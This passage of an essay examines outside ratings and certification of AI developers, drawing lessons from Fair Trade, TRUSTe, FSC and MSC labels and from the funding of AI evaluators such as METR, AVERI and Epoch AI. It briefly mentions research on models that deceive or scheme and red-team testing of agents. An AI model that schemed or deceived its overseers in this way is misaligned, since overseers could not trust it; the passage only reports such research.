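Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and took the rising number of answers as a sign that the companies care. Of the six companies rated in every edition, two answered the first survey, three answered the second, and five answered each of the last two. Meta answered for the first time in 2026, while xAI, which had answered every previous survey, did not. The institute's press release, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short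 of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), presented the five answers of December 2025 as a win for transparency.

Companies had other reasons to answer. The second survey was shorter, with 34 questions instead of 85, and new laws in Europe and California were making developers write down much of the same information anyway. Answering also raises a company's score directly, because taking part is one of the indicators. In the first edition, a company that did not engage lost one grade step in one domain, or roughly 0.05 points overall. That is tiny, but it is more than the gap between OpenAI's score and a C+ in 2026. If a rater rewards firms for answering its questions, the number of answers is poor evidence that the firms have become safer.

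The survey has still been useful because it gave Meta and Google DeepMind, which have not published whistleblower policies, a way to share some details with reviewers. But companies can be criticised for answering candidly. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside testing related to internal use, and it admitted that the testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time. The institute then told it to test earlier. The advice was sound, but a competitor that kept quiet avoided this criticism. Raters need to mark silence at least as harshly as an honest admission, or companies will stop making such admissions.

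Whistleblower policies offer a more specific test of influence. In July 2025 the institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta to publish theirs in full, as OpenAI had. Anthropic promised to do so by the next edition and had done it by June 2026, but the other three had not. Anthropic may have published for other reasons, since California had passed a law protecting AI whistleblowers in the meantime and other groups were asking for the same thing.

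The institute's most important recommendation was that every company publish a concrete plan for controlling the very powerful AI it hopes to build. A year later, reviewers found that no company had a credible plan. A company can easily publish a policy it already has, but a credible control plan might require it to slow down. This fits Chatterji and Toffel's finding that firms respond more when improvements are cheap.

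The weakened pledges don't prove that ratings fail, either. Competition was pushing developers to release models quickly, and without public scrutiny they might have abandoned their promises sooner or without explanation. Anthropic did not mention ratings among its reasons, so there is no direct evidence that the Index delayed or encouraged the change. Chatterji and Toffel compared rated firms with similar unrated ones, but that isn't possible here because the institute rates nearly all the leading developers. The sample would also be small, at nine firms, even if half of them were unrated.

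The institute could test how much its recommendations influence companies by withholding some of them at random. Suppose it wrote ten equally demanding recommendations for each of nine companies, published a random half, and withheld the rest until the next edition six months later. If companies adopted 15 of the 45 published recommendations and only 5 of the 45 unpublished ones, the difference would probably not be due to chance. Urgent safety advice should not wait six months, so the experiment would have to use less urgent recommendations. Companies might also guess some of the withheld advice from the list of indicators, which would make the Index look less influential than it is.

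## Labels and the buyers who respond to them

A label gives a company a reason to improve only if buyers pay more for labelled goods, choose them over others at the same price, or refuse to buy goods without the label. A bad grade can embarrass a company even if its sales don't fall.

Suppose a company has yearly sales $R$ and earns a profit of $m$ on each dollar of sales. A fraction $f$ of those sales depends on having the label, and qualifying for it costs $C$ a year. The company gains from applying when

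$$f \, m \, R > C$$

A hypothetical sawmill has yearly sales of $10 million, makes a profit of 20 cents on the dollar, and would have to spend $150,000 a year to qualify for a label. If shoppers who look for the label account for 5% of its sales, the label is worth $100,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the sawmill does without it. If a single retailer buys 30% of its wood and insists on the label, the label is worth $600,000 a year.

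### Shoppers and Fair Trade coffee

The best evidence on shoppers comes from an experiment that Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira report in *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade*. In 2008 and 2009, they tested labels in 26 stores of an American grocery chain, using the chain's two best-selling Fair Trade coffees, which customers scooped from bins. They paired similar stores and randomly chose one from each pair to display a Fair Trade label on the bins for four weeks. The other store displayed a label of the same size and colour that carried only the brand name. The stores then swapped labels.

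Sales of the two coffees were about 10% higher when they carried the Fair Trade label. Some of the gain came from buyers switching from other coffees, since sales of a similar dark roast fell by about 9%. Total sales of coffee from the bins rose by only 1.6%, an increase that could have been due to chance.

In a second test, the stores raised the price of both coffees by a dollar a pound, with a sign linking the higher price to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99, although the estimate is imprecise and could be consistent with a fall of about 13%. Sales of the cheaper coffee fell by 30% when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99. In a survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than half of American coffee buyers had said they would pay at least a dollar a pound extra for Fair Trade.

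Hainmueller and Hiscox found the same split in a later experiment in 111 Banana Republic factory stores. Labels about fair labour standards raised sales of a more expensive women's item by 14% but had no discernible effect on cheaper items.

The coffee experiment is good evidence that some shoppers do care about what a label certifies, because its placebo label rules out the effect of a new sticker. But the sums are small. The two coffees together sold for about $300 a week in each store, so a 10% rise that lasted all year would have been worth about $40,000 across all 26 stores, before costs. That might persuade a chain to add a label its supplier already has, but it would not pay for much change on a farm.

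### Retailers and insurers

In August 1999 the DIY chain Home Depot promised to stop selling wood from endangered areas by the end of 2002 and to give preference to certified wood. Rainforest Action Network, which had campaigned against the company for two years, says Home Depot controlled close to 10% of the world's lumber market. According to Trillium Asset Management's *Home Depot’s Endangered Forest Policy* (2004), Trillium and a foundation had put a shareholder resolution to the company's annual meeting three months before the promise, after more than a year of protests at its stores.

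Campaigners could picket one company, but they had no hope of persuading millions of people to check their planks for the FSC label. The company then needed a label for its own purposes, whether or not its customers noticed it. Home Depot explained that inspecting forestry practices on site around the world was nearly impossible, so it recognised FSC certification.

A retailer's promise can be loose, however. Home Depot's 1999 statement did not require FSC certification by name, and BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* called the commitment "somewhat vague". According to BuildingGreen's *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies*, Home Depot's main competitor, Lowe's, said a year later that it would prefer FSC certificates to all others, so its suppliers knew which of the rival forest labels to get. Such promises also don't necessarily get stronger with time. More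 than two decades later, the environmental group NRDC complained in *Home Depot* that the company was still taking a hands-off approach to its forest policy.

Fire insurers gave a label force in a different way. In the 1890s electric lighting was new, and bad wiring set fire to insured buildings. In 1894 the engineer William Henry Merrill, backed by insurers, started a testing laboratory in Chicago that became Underwriters Laboratories. It tested products such as wires and fire doors, listed the ones that passed, and later sent inspectors to factories to check that the goods being made matched the tested sample. Insurers and local electrical inspectors used the lists, so an owner who fitted unlisted equipment risked trouble with both.

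Manufacturers eventually paid for these tests, which gave Underwriters Laboratories the usual reason to please its clients. But insurers paid for fire damage, so they would have noticed a rise in claims if the laboratory had started passing bad wire. Timber buyers get no such feedback, because a retailer loses nothing directly when a certified forest turns out to be badly managed.

### TRUSTe

TRUSTe, founded as a non-profit in 1997, let websites display its privacy seal if they met its rules on handling personal data. Microsoft and eBay both displayed it. No large buyer insisted on such seals, and no insurer paid for mistakes. In 1999 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, endorsed privacy seals as an alternative to comprehensive regulation of online privacy.

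Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked how websites with the seal behaved. The data came from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board Edelman sat. Its software visited websites, gave each sign-up form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed downloads on test computers to look for spyware. Edelman compared these results with TRUSTe's list of members, for about half a million popular sites:

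| | Certified by TRUSTe | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 874 | 515,309 |
| Untrustworthy | 50 | 13,148 |
| Share untrustworthy | 5.4% | 2.5% |

A certified site was more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as an uncertified one. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for the sites' popularity and, separately, when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

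Edelman also derived the condition under which a seal tells a careful reader anything good. Let $t$ mean that a site is trustworthy and $s$ that it has the seal. Seeing the seal should raise a reader's confidence only if

$$P(s \mid t) > P(s \mid \text{not } t)$$

A seal helps buyers only if good sites get it more often than bad ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had the seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. A buyer who knew this would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

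Selection effects usually make a scheme look better than it is, since well-run firms find it easier to qualify. Here the effect went the other way. Economists call this adverse selection, where the least deserving applicants want the certificate most. Suppose the seal costs $6,000 a year and is worth $2,000 to a famous shop that customers already trust, $10,000 to an honest newcomer, and $20,000 to a company that hides spyware in free screensavers. If everyone passes, the newcomer and the spyware company apply, and half the sealed sites are bad. If the scheme catches four out of five bad applicants and keeps their fees, the seal is worth an average of only $4,000 to the spyware company, less than the fee, so it doesn't apply.

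TRUSTe's review relied heavily on what applicants reported about themselves. Edelman found records of only two revoked certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints since January 2003 had led TRUSTe to require a change from a member. TRUSTe cleared Gratis Internet after complaints in 2004, but New York's attorney general later found that the company had sold the details of 7.2 million users in violation of its own privacy policy.

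The seal could survive this because users learned slowly. TRUSTe's first members were reputable companies, and later members benefited from their reputation. The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. Edelman had to judge the older members by their later behaviour, so this trend is less certain than the main comparison.

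TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to change something first. It could also fairly object to what Edelman measured, because the seal covered privacy practices, and a site could flood its users with email and still comply with TRUSTe's rules. Edelman answered that users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. Both points can be true, and if they are, the seal misled people even though its small print was accurate.

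BBBOnLine, a stricter rival run by the Better Business Bureau, appeared to do better. It required applicants to belong to a local bureau and examined them in more detail, and only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy. With so few bad sites, the difference could be due to chance, and among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate is slightly in the opposite direction. BBBOnLine was also slow and small, and it closed the privacy seal to new applicants soon after Edelman drafted the paper.

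The FTC took action against TRUSTe in November 2014. Its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify every member annually but had skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe had also become a for-profit company in 2008, yet it kept certifying clients whose privacy policies called it a non-profit, some of them until 2013. TRUSTe replied that the missed reviews were less than 10% of those due and that all involved clients on multi-year agreements.

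TRUSTe paid $200,000, less than $200 for each missed review, when it charged fees of up to $7,999 a year. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Consumer, Children's, and Privacy Groups Challenge Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Settlement* called the deal too lenient. The final order, which FTC (2015) announced that March, barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process or giving clients inaccurate wording about it.

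In April 2017 TRUSTe settled with New York's attorney general for another $100,000. According to Hunton (2017), the attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan the children's pages of most or all of 32 customers for tracking software.

The FTC based its case on what TRUSTe had told the public about its own checks, not on whether TRUSTe had certified bad websites. An NGO that certifies AI developers would run the same legal risk if it advertised quarterly tests and then ran out of staff to do them.

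### When everyone can get the label

Fair Trade coffee had the opposite problem to TRUSTe's. Its price rules worked as promised, but so many farmers qualified that most of the benefit disappeared.

Buyers of Fair Trade coffee must pay at least a fixed minimum price, plus a premium for community projects. Any cooperative of small farmers that meets the standards can join, with no limit on the total amount of coffee. Cooperatives pay to certify all their coffee and then sell as much of it as they can on Fair Trade terms. De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet (2015), in *Fair Trade and Free Entry*, write the benefit per pound of certified coffee as

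$$B = s\,\bigl(\rho + \max\{0,\; p_f - p\}\bigr) - c$$

where $s$ is the share of certified coffee that finds a Fair Trade buyer, $\rho$ the community premium, $p_f$ the minimum price, $p$ the market price and $c$ the cost of certification. As long as $B$ is positive, more cooperatives join. They compete for the same buyers, $s$ falls, and $B$ shrinks towards zero. With a premium of 10 cents, a cost of 3 cents and a market price above the minimum, the gain is gone once only 30% of certified coffee sells as Fair Trade.

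De Janvry and colleagues tested this on the records of a large association of coffee cooperatives in Central America from 1997 to 2009. The association often split a single delivery between Fair Trade and ordinary buyers, so the researchers could compare prices for the same beans. All of the association's coffee was certified, but the association never sold more than 28% of it as Fair Trade. When world prices collapsed, Fair Trade buyers paid over 60 cents a pound more than the market, and the share sold as Fair Trade fell as low as 13%.

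After certification costs, farmers gained an average of 2.5 cents a pound over the whole period but lost 1.2 cents a pound in the last five years. Even if the full gain had reached a typical grower in Guatemala, it would have come to about $50 a year. The certifiers earned a fee for each certificate, so they had no financial reason to turn anyone away.

Other research is more favorable to the scheme. Dragusanu, Montero and Nunn (2018), in *The Effects of Fair Trade Certification*, studied all Costa Rican coffee mills from 1999 to 2014 and found higher sales and revenues at certified mills when the minimum price was above the market price. Farm owners' incomes rose, but unskilled workers' did not. Both studies find that the scheme helps most when coffee is cheap, but their estimates differ on how much benefit remains after everyone has joined.

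Unlike Fair Trade, which aims to raise producers' incomes, a safety label aims to change what firms do, so it would be a success if every AI developer qualified for a strict one. But a developer would then no longer gain customers by holding the label. Its only reason to keep paying for good safeguards would be the fear of losing the label, so the scheme would have to be willing to withdraw it.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify

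The two AI certificates that companies most often mention answer different questions.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | A company's system for managing its AI work | An AI agent and the safeguards around it |
| Who checks | Certification bodies such as Schellman and BSI | Audit firms working to the AI Underwriting Company's standard |
| How often | Yearly visits, with full reassessment every three years | Technical tests every quarter |
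| Early holders | Anthropic; parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Makers of agents, such as the voice company ElevenLabs |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, a company has to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and audit itself. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Schellman issued it, so Desai, Schellman's chief executive, writes about weak AI assessments as the head of a company that has worked for one of the developers concerned. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Microsoft announced certificates for particular products or services in 2024 and 2025.

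AIUC-1 is closer to a performance standard, because testers try to make the agent misbehave. Companies can now combine it with a SOC 2 examination, in which accountants check a firm's controls in areas such as data security. Desai calls the combination promising and says it includes quarterly retesting as risks evolve. A result can still go out of date between tests.

Neither certificate limits what a frontier model may be able to do. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor checks that the company assesses risks, but the company decides which risks to accept and which part of its business the certificate covers. AIUC-1 calls for safeguards against dangerous misuse, but it concerns the product a customer buys. A developer could hold both certificates and still have an unreleased model that can break into other companies' computers, poor protection against its theft, and no plan for stopping if tests went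 wrong. Anthropic had held its ISO certificate for eighteen months when the Safety Index reviewers gave the company a D+ for existential safety.

### Who would act on a frontier safety label?

Corporate customers are the buyers most likely to respond to a label, since they already ask suppliers for certificates. Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy & Technology, argue in *Going pro?* (2025) that procurement can be a meaningful way to get companies to adopt outside checks. But customers mainly want protection from their own losses, and most of the losses from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

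Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to answer customers, and each year there is a 4% chance that the agent leaks data at a cost of $5 million. A label that halves the risk is worth $100,000 a year to the bank. Now suppose a developer's model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, spread evenly over a million firms including the bank. The bank's expected loss is $50 a year, so a label that halved the risk would be worth at most $25 a year to it. The actual value would be lower, because the bank would suffer the damage whichever developer it bought from. Customers will therefore pay for a label like AIUC-1 long before they pay for a frontier safety label.

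Home Depot similarly had little to lose directly from logging in distant forests, and it acted after protesters made the logging a problem for the company. NGOs that want customers to act on a frontier label will probably have to put similar pressure on a few well-known banks or retailers by publicly asking why they buy from an uncertified developer.

Insurers would act on the label where they expect to pay claims, as they did with wiring. They are therefore more likely to ask for AIUC-1 than for a frontier label, because an insurer cannot lose more than its capital in a catastrophe.

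Investors in a single developer care about lawsuits and lost contracts, and may prefer whichever label is cheapest. A pension fund that owns shares in thousands of companies could press developers to get a strict label, because a disaster that damaged the whole economy would hurt most of what it owns. It could also press the companies that buy from developers, as Trillium did with Home Depot.

Governments have the best reasons to act, because they buy a great deal of software and their citizens bear the damage, but they have not settled on a label to ask for. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance (checks on whether AI systems deserve trust) and said the quality of their services was unclear. The UK's national accreditation service had not accredited any of the bodies issuing certificates of competence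 in the field. The roadmap left the certification of AI products out of its scope and gave priority to building a profession of qualified assessors.

That caution is reasonable, but it delays government contracts that name a particular safety label, as Lowe's named FSC. In the meantime, an NGO could draft a purchasing clause that names the label and offer it to a single department or city.

### Wording that limits the claim

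A company with a narrow certificate has an incentive to let people think it is a broad one. Desai warns that when an assessment leaves out major risks, customers might mistake its limited findings for a wider endorsement. Groves and colleagues doubt that anyone can assess an AI system as a whole against a single standard. The British roadmap adds that certifying methods while experts are still arguing about them can suggest an agreement that doesn't exist.

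Publishing a certification's scope somewhere is not enough. TRUSTe's seal linked to a page that named the certified company, gave the dates and led to the full requirements. But TRUSTe's advertising, quoted in the FTC's complaint, called it "the #1 privacy brand", and few people signing up for free screensavers would have clicked through to the requirements.

The limits therefore have to be part of the label itself. An NGO that had tested one model for one danger could license a statement like this:

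> Outside testers spent 200 hours in March trying to get help with biological weapons from Model X, version 3, and did not succeed. They did not test for cyberattacks, theft of the model, or risks from models used only inside the company. This result expires on 30 June, or earlier if the developer changes the model or its filters.

The statement names a model, not a company, and avoids the word "safe". It gives an expiry date, so the claim lapses automatically if a retest is missed. The licence should forbid the developer to shorten the text or to use the NGO's logo without the full text. Someone also has to check the developer's website and sales material regularly, since TRUSTe's clients were still calling it a non-profit five years after it had stopped being one.

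Shoppers would never read three sentences on a packet of coffee, but length matters less on a frontier label because the buyers most likely to act on it have procurement staff who read contracts for a living. An NGO could give the statement only to those buyers and issue no public seal, so the developer would have no badge to put on its home page.

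## How the overseeing NGOs are funded and staffed

Label owners have to pay their staff, and so do NGOs that rate companies without their consent. An NGO's funders may influence what it is willing to say, even if no audited firm pays it a fee.

### Royalties on labelled fish

The Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) earns most of its income from companies that put its blue label on consumer products. According to *Small is beautiful, but large is certified* (Le Manach, Jacquet and colleagues, 2020), these companies pay an annual fee and a royalty that starts at 0.5% of the seafood's wholesale value. These payments made up 80% of the MSC's income in 2019 and 93.2% of its £36.9 million income in the year to March 2026 (Marine Stewardship Council, 2026). The MSC gets none of the fees that fisheries pay for their assessments.

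Royalties make some certificates far more valuable to the MSC than others. An octopus fishery in western Asturias, Spain, catches about 40 tonnes a year, while the Alaska pollock fisheries catch about 1.5 million. Suppose that octopus sells for £10 a kilo wholesale and pollock for £3, and that all the octopus but only a tenth of the pollock carries the label. At a 0.5% royalty, the MSC would earn £2,000 a year from the octopus and £2.25 million from the pollock.

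Le Manach and colleagues argue that the MSC certifies mostly industrial fishing but advertises small-scale fishing. They classified 399 photographs that the MSC had used in reports and on Facebook since 2009. Boats under 12 metres that didn't tow their gear appeared in 49% of the photographs but landed 7% of the certified catch. Le Manach and colleagues also think the MSC can reach its 2030 target, to have a third of the world's catch certified or working towards certification, only by certifying more large fisheries, which would also raise its income.

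The MSC called the conclusions "wholly untrue". In *Conclusions presented in the Plos One paper*, it objected that the photographs came from only one of its 18 Facebook accounts, and that neither boat size nor gear determines whether a fishery is sustainable. It said about 16% of the fisheries it certifies are small-scale, and pointed to its grants and training for others. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Le Manach works for BLOOM, a French group that campaigns against industrial fishing.

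The photographs are good evidence about the MSC's advertising but weak evidence that royalties influence certification. A full assessment cost between $15,000 and $120,000, which large fleets can afford more easily, so large fisheries would probably dominate even if the MSC were funded by donations. A better test would be whether the MSC relaxes its rules most where the most royalties are at stake.

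WWF, which co-founded the MSC, criticized it in a paper that leaked in 2016. According to National Fisherman's *Leaked WWF report levels harsh criticism of MSC*, WWF wrote that there was growing "circumstantial evidence" of a conflict between the MSC's royalties and its role as an impartial standard-setter. WWF also alleged that the MSC had used questionable practices that weakened rules against overfishing. The MSC denied any conflict of interest. According to ICSF, a group that supports fishworkers, WWF told *The Times* that the paper was an unreviewed internal draft.

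The MSC's main defence, in its *Our funding and finances*, is that it receives no income from assessments. This removes the incentive to pass any particular applicant, but not the incentive to write a standard that large fisheries can meet. If a stricter rule drove out fisheries that supply 30% of labelled sales, the MSC would lose about £10 million a year. It could probably absorb that loss for a while, because it held £46.6 million in funds in March 2026. Reserves like these are an underrated protection for a scheme owner because they give it time to find other income after an unpopular decision.

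An AI label that charged royalties would depend on even fewer companies. If it took 0.1% of each certified developer's sales, a developer with sales of $20 billion would pay it $20 million a year, and the label might have to lay off most of its staff if it withdrew that developer's certificate. A flat fee that covers only the cost of running the licence would be much less of a problem.

### WWF stayed and Greenpeace left

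WWF helped found certification schemes and also works with companies that buy certified goods. For example, it has had a forest partnership since 2002 with IKEA, which sells furniture made from FSC-certified wood. If WWF criticized the FSC label, it would also be criticizing IKEA's main evidence of good conduct.

WWF also had several roles at the MSC. The MSC's chief executive, Rupert Howes, told a British parliamentary hearing that a former head of WWF was one of his trustees (Environmental Audit Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2018). Louise Heaps of WWF's British branch sat on the MSC's stakeholder council, and WWF organisations in Britain and Sweden have given the MSC money. Heaps still criticised the MSC in front of Howes, saying that WWF had questioned why some higher-risk fisheries had received certificates and that the certification body should not make the final decision alone.

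NGOs can get results by staying inside a scheme. Howes credited WWF and BirdLife International with using the MSC process to cut albatross deaths in South Africa's hake fishery by 99%. According to IntraFish, the parliamentary committee also recommended that the MSC address WWF's complaints in its next review of the standard. But WWF's harshest criticism reached the public through a leak, and readers can't tell how much else it has kept private to protect these relationships.

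In March 2018, Greenpeace International announced that it would not renew its membership of FSC, saying it no longer had confidence that FSC alone could consistently guarantee enough protection. It thought the scheme's quality varied too much between regions. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Greenpeace Intl ends membership with Forest Stewardship Council* (2018), Greenpeace wanted FSC to publish audit reports and maps of certified forests.

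Greenpeace and FSC also disagreed about FSC's purpose. ABC News' *Greenpeace leaves sustainable wood certification group* (2018) quotes Greenpeace's charge that FSC had become a "tool for forestry and timber extraction". FSC denied allowing deforestation and said that responsible forestry, including harvesting, was its core mandate. A group that wants less logging can cooperate for years with a scheme designed to improve logging, until they disagree about a forest that the group wants left unlogged.

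The Forest Stewardship Council's American branch presented Greenpeace International's exit from FSC as part of Greenpeace's decentralisation (*Statement about Greenpeace International*, 2018). That was partly right, but Greenpeace USA (2018) gave FSC's uneven quality as one reason for the exit. Greenpeace USA itself remained a member because it still found the label useful in North America.

The Forest Stewardship Council said the exit would not change the balance between its chambers. This is formally true, because the environmental chamber's share of the vote is fixed, but the exit of strict members can change how that chamber votes. Suppose the chamber has 11 groups with equal votes, and it rejects a motion by six votes to five. If two of the six opponents had left, the chamber would have approved the motion by five votes to four.

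Greenpeace didn't quickly win its demands by leaving FSC either. In October 2021, 33 NGOs, including Greenpeace's Indonesian and Russian branches, were still asking FSC's board for public maps and fuller audit summaries. Their letter, Earthsight's *The urgent need for immediate structural reform at FSC* (2021), also said that industry was increasingly drowning out the environmental chamber and that Fern, another forest group, had left too.

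### Who pays the bodies that oversee AI

The NGOs that oversee AI developers rely mostly on donations. The table draws on Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, Brundage's account of AVERI's launch, Epoch AI's *Funders* and METR's description of itself. Epoch AI is a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds tests for models.

| Organisation | Main income | What it refuses | Ties to developers |
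|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | A 2021 gift from the programmer Vitalik Buterin, part of it an endowment | Money from Big Tech, AI companies and governments | A director invested early in Anthropic |
| METR | Foundations, individuals and the UK's AI Security Institute; a small EU contract | Money from AI companies; gifts from frontier developers' employees | Free use of models |
| AVERI | Foundations, individuals and the AI Underwriting Company | Cash from developers | Free credits; gifts from developers' current and former staff |
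| Epoch AI | Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder | No general ban | Paid projects for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic |

The Future of Life Institute is the hardest of the four to put under financial pressure. It did little fundraising in 2025 and used its endowment to cover the gap between its income and its $46.2 million of spending. Elon Musk funded its first grant programme, but the institute says it would not now accept money from his AI company, xAI. Its reviewers gave xAI an F in 2026, so Musk's earlier gift evidently did not lead to a good grade.

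Jaan Tallinn's position is more awkward because he is one of the Future of Life Institute's five directors, has donated to it, and was an early investor in Anthropic, which has come first in every edition of the institute's Safety Index. The institute once described him as the only donor who influenced its positions, and it now says that he takes part in decisions under the same conflict-of-interest policy as the other directors. In the forum thread *These investors were Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried*, Tallinn argues that Anthropic would have raised as much money without these investors. Even if he is right, he may still gain when Anthropic does well. Outside reviewers set the grades, so he has no direct say in them, but the institute should disclose his investment beside the results.

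METR's rules on gifts from AI developers' employees have become stricter. In an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder Elizabeth Barnes, who used to work at OpenAI, said that METR was open to such gifts. It excluded senior decision-makers and kept the gifts below half its funding. METR now refuses all gifts from developers' employees.

AVERI accepts gifts from non-executive employees of AI developers. Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, told Fortune that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. They may well want tougher scrutiny than their employers do, but many employees own shares in their company, and a report that delayed a profitable release could cost them money. AVERI says that no donor provides a majority of its funding, but doesn't say how much comes from developers' staff in total.

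AVERI does not take cash from developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), but it has received credits for testing from six of them. Another donor, the AI Underwriting Company, owns the AIUC-1 standard and would gain if more companies had to buy audits. Mike McCormick, the founder of another funder, Halcyon Futures, sits on AVERI's board. These ties could lead AVERI to recommend more auditing than necessary, whereas people usually worry that capture will lead to too little.

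Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, started with philanthropic grants and has also become a research partner of OpenAI. In 2025 the two published a study on training models not to scheme. The partnership gave Apollo access it could hardly have got otherwise, but an evaluator that has helped design a safety method should not be the only one to judge whether it works.

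Avoiding developers' money can leave an NGO dependent on a single philanthropist. Coefficient Giving, which also supports AVERI, gave about $48 million of the $50 million in donations whose amounts Epoch AI lists. Dustin Moskovitz, the main source of Coefficient's money, was an early investor in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving bars its staff from trading shares on a restricted list, but this rule can't remove a donor's own interests.

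Staff are also scarce. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limited its recruiting because AI companies' pay was rising so fast. AVERI's goal of $13 million for 14 people over two years is about $460,000 per person per year, including costs other than pay. An NGO that can't pay well may have to rely on people who already made their money at a developer or who hope to work for one next.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

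In November 2024, Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians helped write. The best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25%. Epoch AI updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

In January 2025, a post on the LessWrong forum complained that many of the mathematicians who contributed to Epoch AI's project hadn't known that OpenAI was paying for it. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, admitted that this was a mistake. The contract had prevented Epoch AI from naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, and he said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI also had most of the problems and solutions. It had agreed verbally not to train models on them,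 and Epoch AI was keeping a separate set that OpenAI hadn't seen.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI broke the agreement. When Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model solved only about 10% of the problems, but OpenAI may have tested a different version with more computing power. The secrecy was still harmful because readers saw an apparently independent benchmark without knowing that the company announcing the record had paid for it, and the mathematicians lost the chance to refuse.

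Epoch AI has kept working for OpenAI, which is listed as the client for a 2026 FrontierMath data audit. It now promises to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry, and before accepting work it plans to publish, it asks whether it will have full editorial independence. But it discloses the sizes of the donations it receives and not of its contracts, so readers can't calculate how much it depends on OpenAI.

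A secret holdout set would have been more useful than a promise not to train on the test. If a company funds a test, the evaluator can give it a few sample problems and keep the rest until the model's final version is ready. The company then learns what kind of problems to expect but can't train on the answers to the rest.

### Raters who campaign

Companies sometimes make the opposite complaint, that their judges want strict regulation and will give them low marks to help bring it about. The Future of Life Institute is the obvious target. It called for a pause in the development of the most powerful models in 2023, and in 2025 it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than it spent on employees. Its 2026 panel included the head of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and the founder of Evitable, which warns the public about AI risks. SaferAI, the French rater, has helped develop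 technical standards for the EU's AI Act, so it may be inclined to favour firms that already follow the practices it recommends.

Suppose two of seven reviewers are campaigners and grade every company one full letter lower than they otherwise would. If everyone grades every domain, each company's score falls by two sevenths of a grade point, or about 0.29, almost one grade step. An industry that deserved a C+ would get a C, although the ranking would stay the same. A campaigner who disliked one company in particular could change the ranking. Because individual grades are confidential, outsiders can't check for either bias.

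An organisation that campaigns can defend a list of yes-or-no findings more easily than a letter grade. Anyone can check whether Mistral has published a safety framework, whereas a C- for existential safety depends heavily on the judge. If the organisation wants to give grades, it would do better to choose some reviewers who oppose the policies it campaigns for and publish their grades separately.

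Critics of a scheme can have hidden interests too. On The Hook, a campaign against the MSC's certification of a Pacific tuna fishery, demanded transparency but would not tell the parliamentary committee who funded it. Caroline Lucas, a member of the committee who had supported the campaign, withdrew her name for that reason. A witness from the campaign agreed that at least one company on its board would benefit if the campaign succeeded.

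Staying out of politics doesn't protect an organisation from suspicion. Howes told the committee that the MSC was not a campaigning body but "a crusty old standard setter", but members still pressed him on whether its label rewarded bad fishing. Epoch AI neither lobbies nor recommends policies, yet it still faced the FrontierMath dispute. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, so it can profit from the industry's growth while staying neutral on policy.

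### Safeguards, tried and untried

| Safeguard | Example | Record in certification |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of funding | MSC's accounts | Long, but disclosure alone has not reduced dependence |
| Income cap | FAR.AI's 10% limit | Little or none for scheme owners |
| Cooling-off period | Two years for former consultants | Established for auditors, not for raters |
| Separate boards | MSC's licensing board | In use, with overlapping members |
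| Published dissents | Opinions attached to American crash reports | Largely untested |

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard and has the longest record. Because the MSC publishes its accounts, WWF and Le Manach et al. could point to its reliance on royalties. But royalties rose from about 73% of the MSC's income at the time of the leak to 93% ten years later, so criticism didn't make it less dependent on them. Disclosure works better when someone can act on it, as the mathematicians could have if they had known about OpenAI's involvement.

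In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, limits revenue from for-profit developers to 10% of its total and keeps the right to publish what it learns, apart from confidential information. It says it has turned down contracts that restricted this right. Because of the cap, losing every developer as a client would hurt FAR.AI but wouldn't close it.

A cap should also count free credits at their list price, or an evaluator could stay under it while depending on a developer for most of its testing. For example, an evaluator with $5 million in donations could carry out one inquiry as large as METR's at OpenAI, which used about $400,000 in credits, and stay under 10%. A second inquiry of that size in the same year would raise credits to about 14% of its funding.

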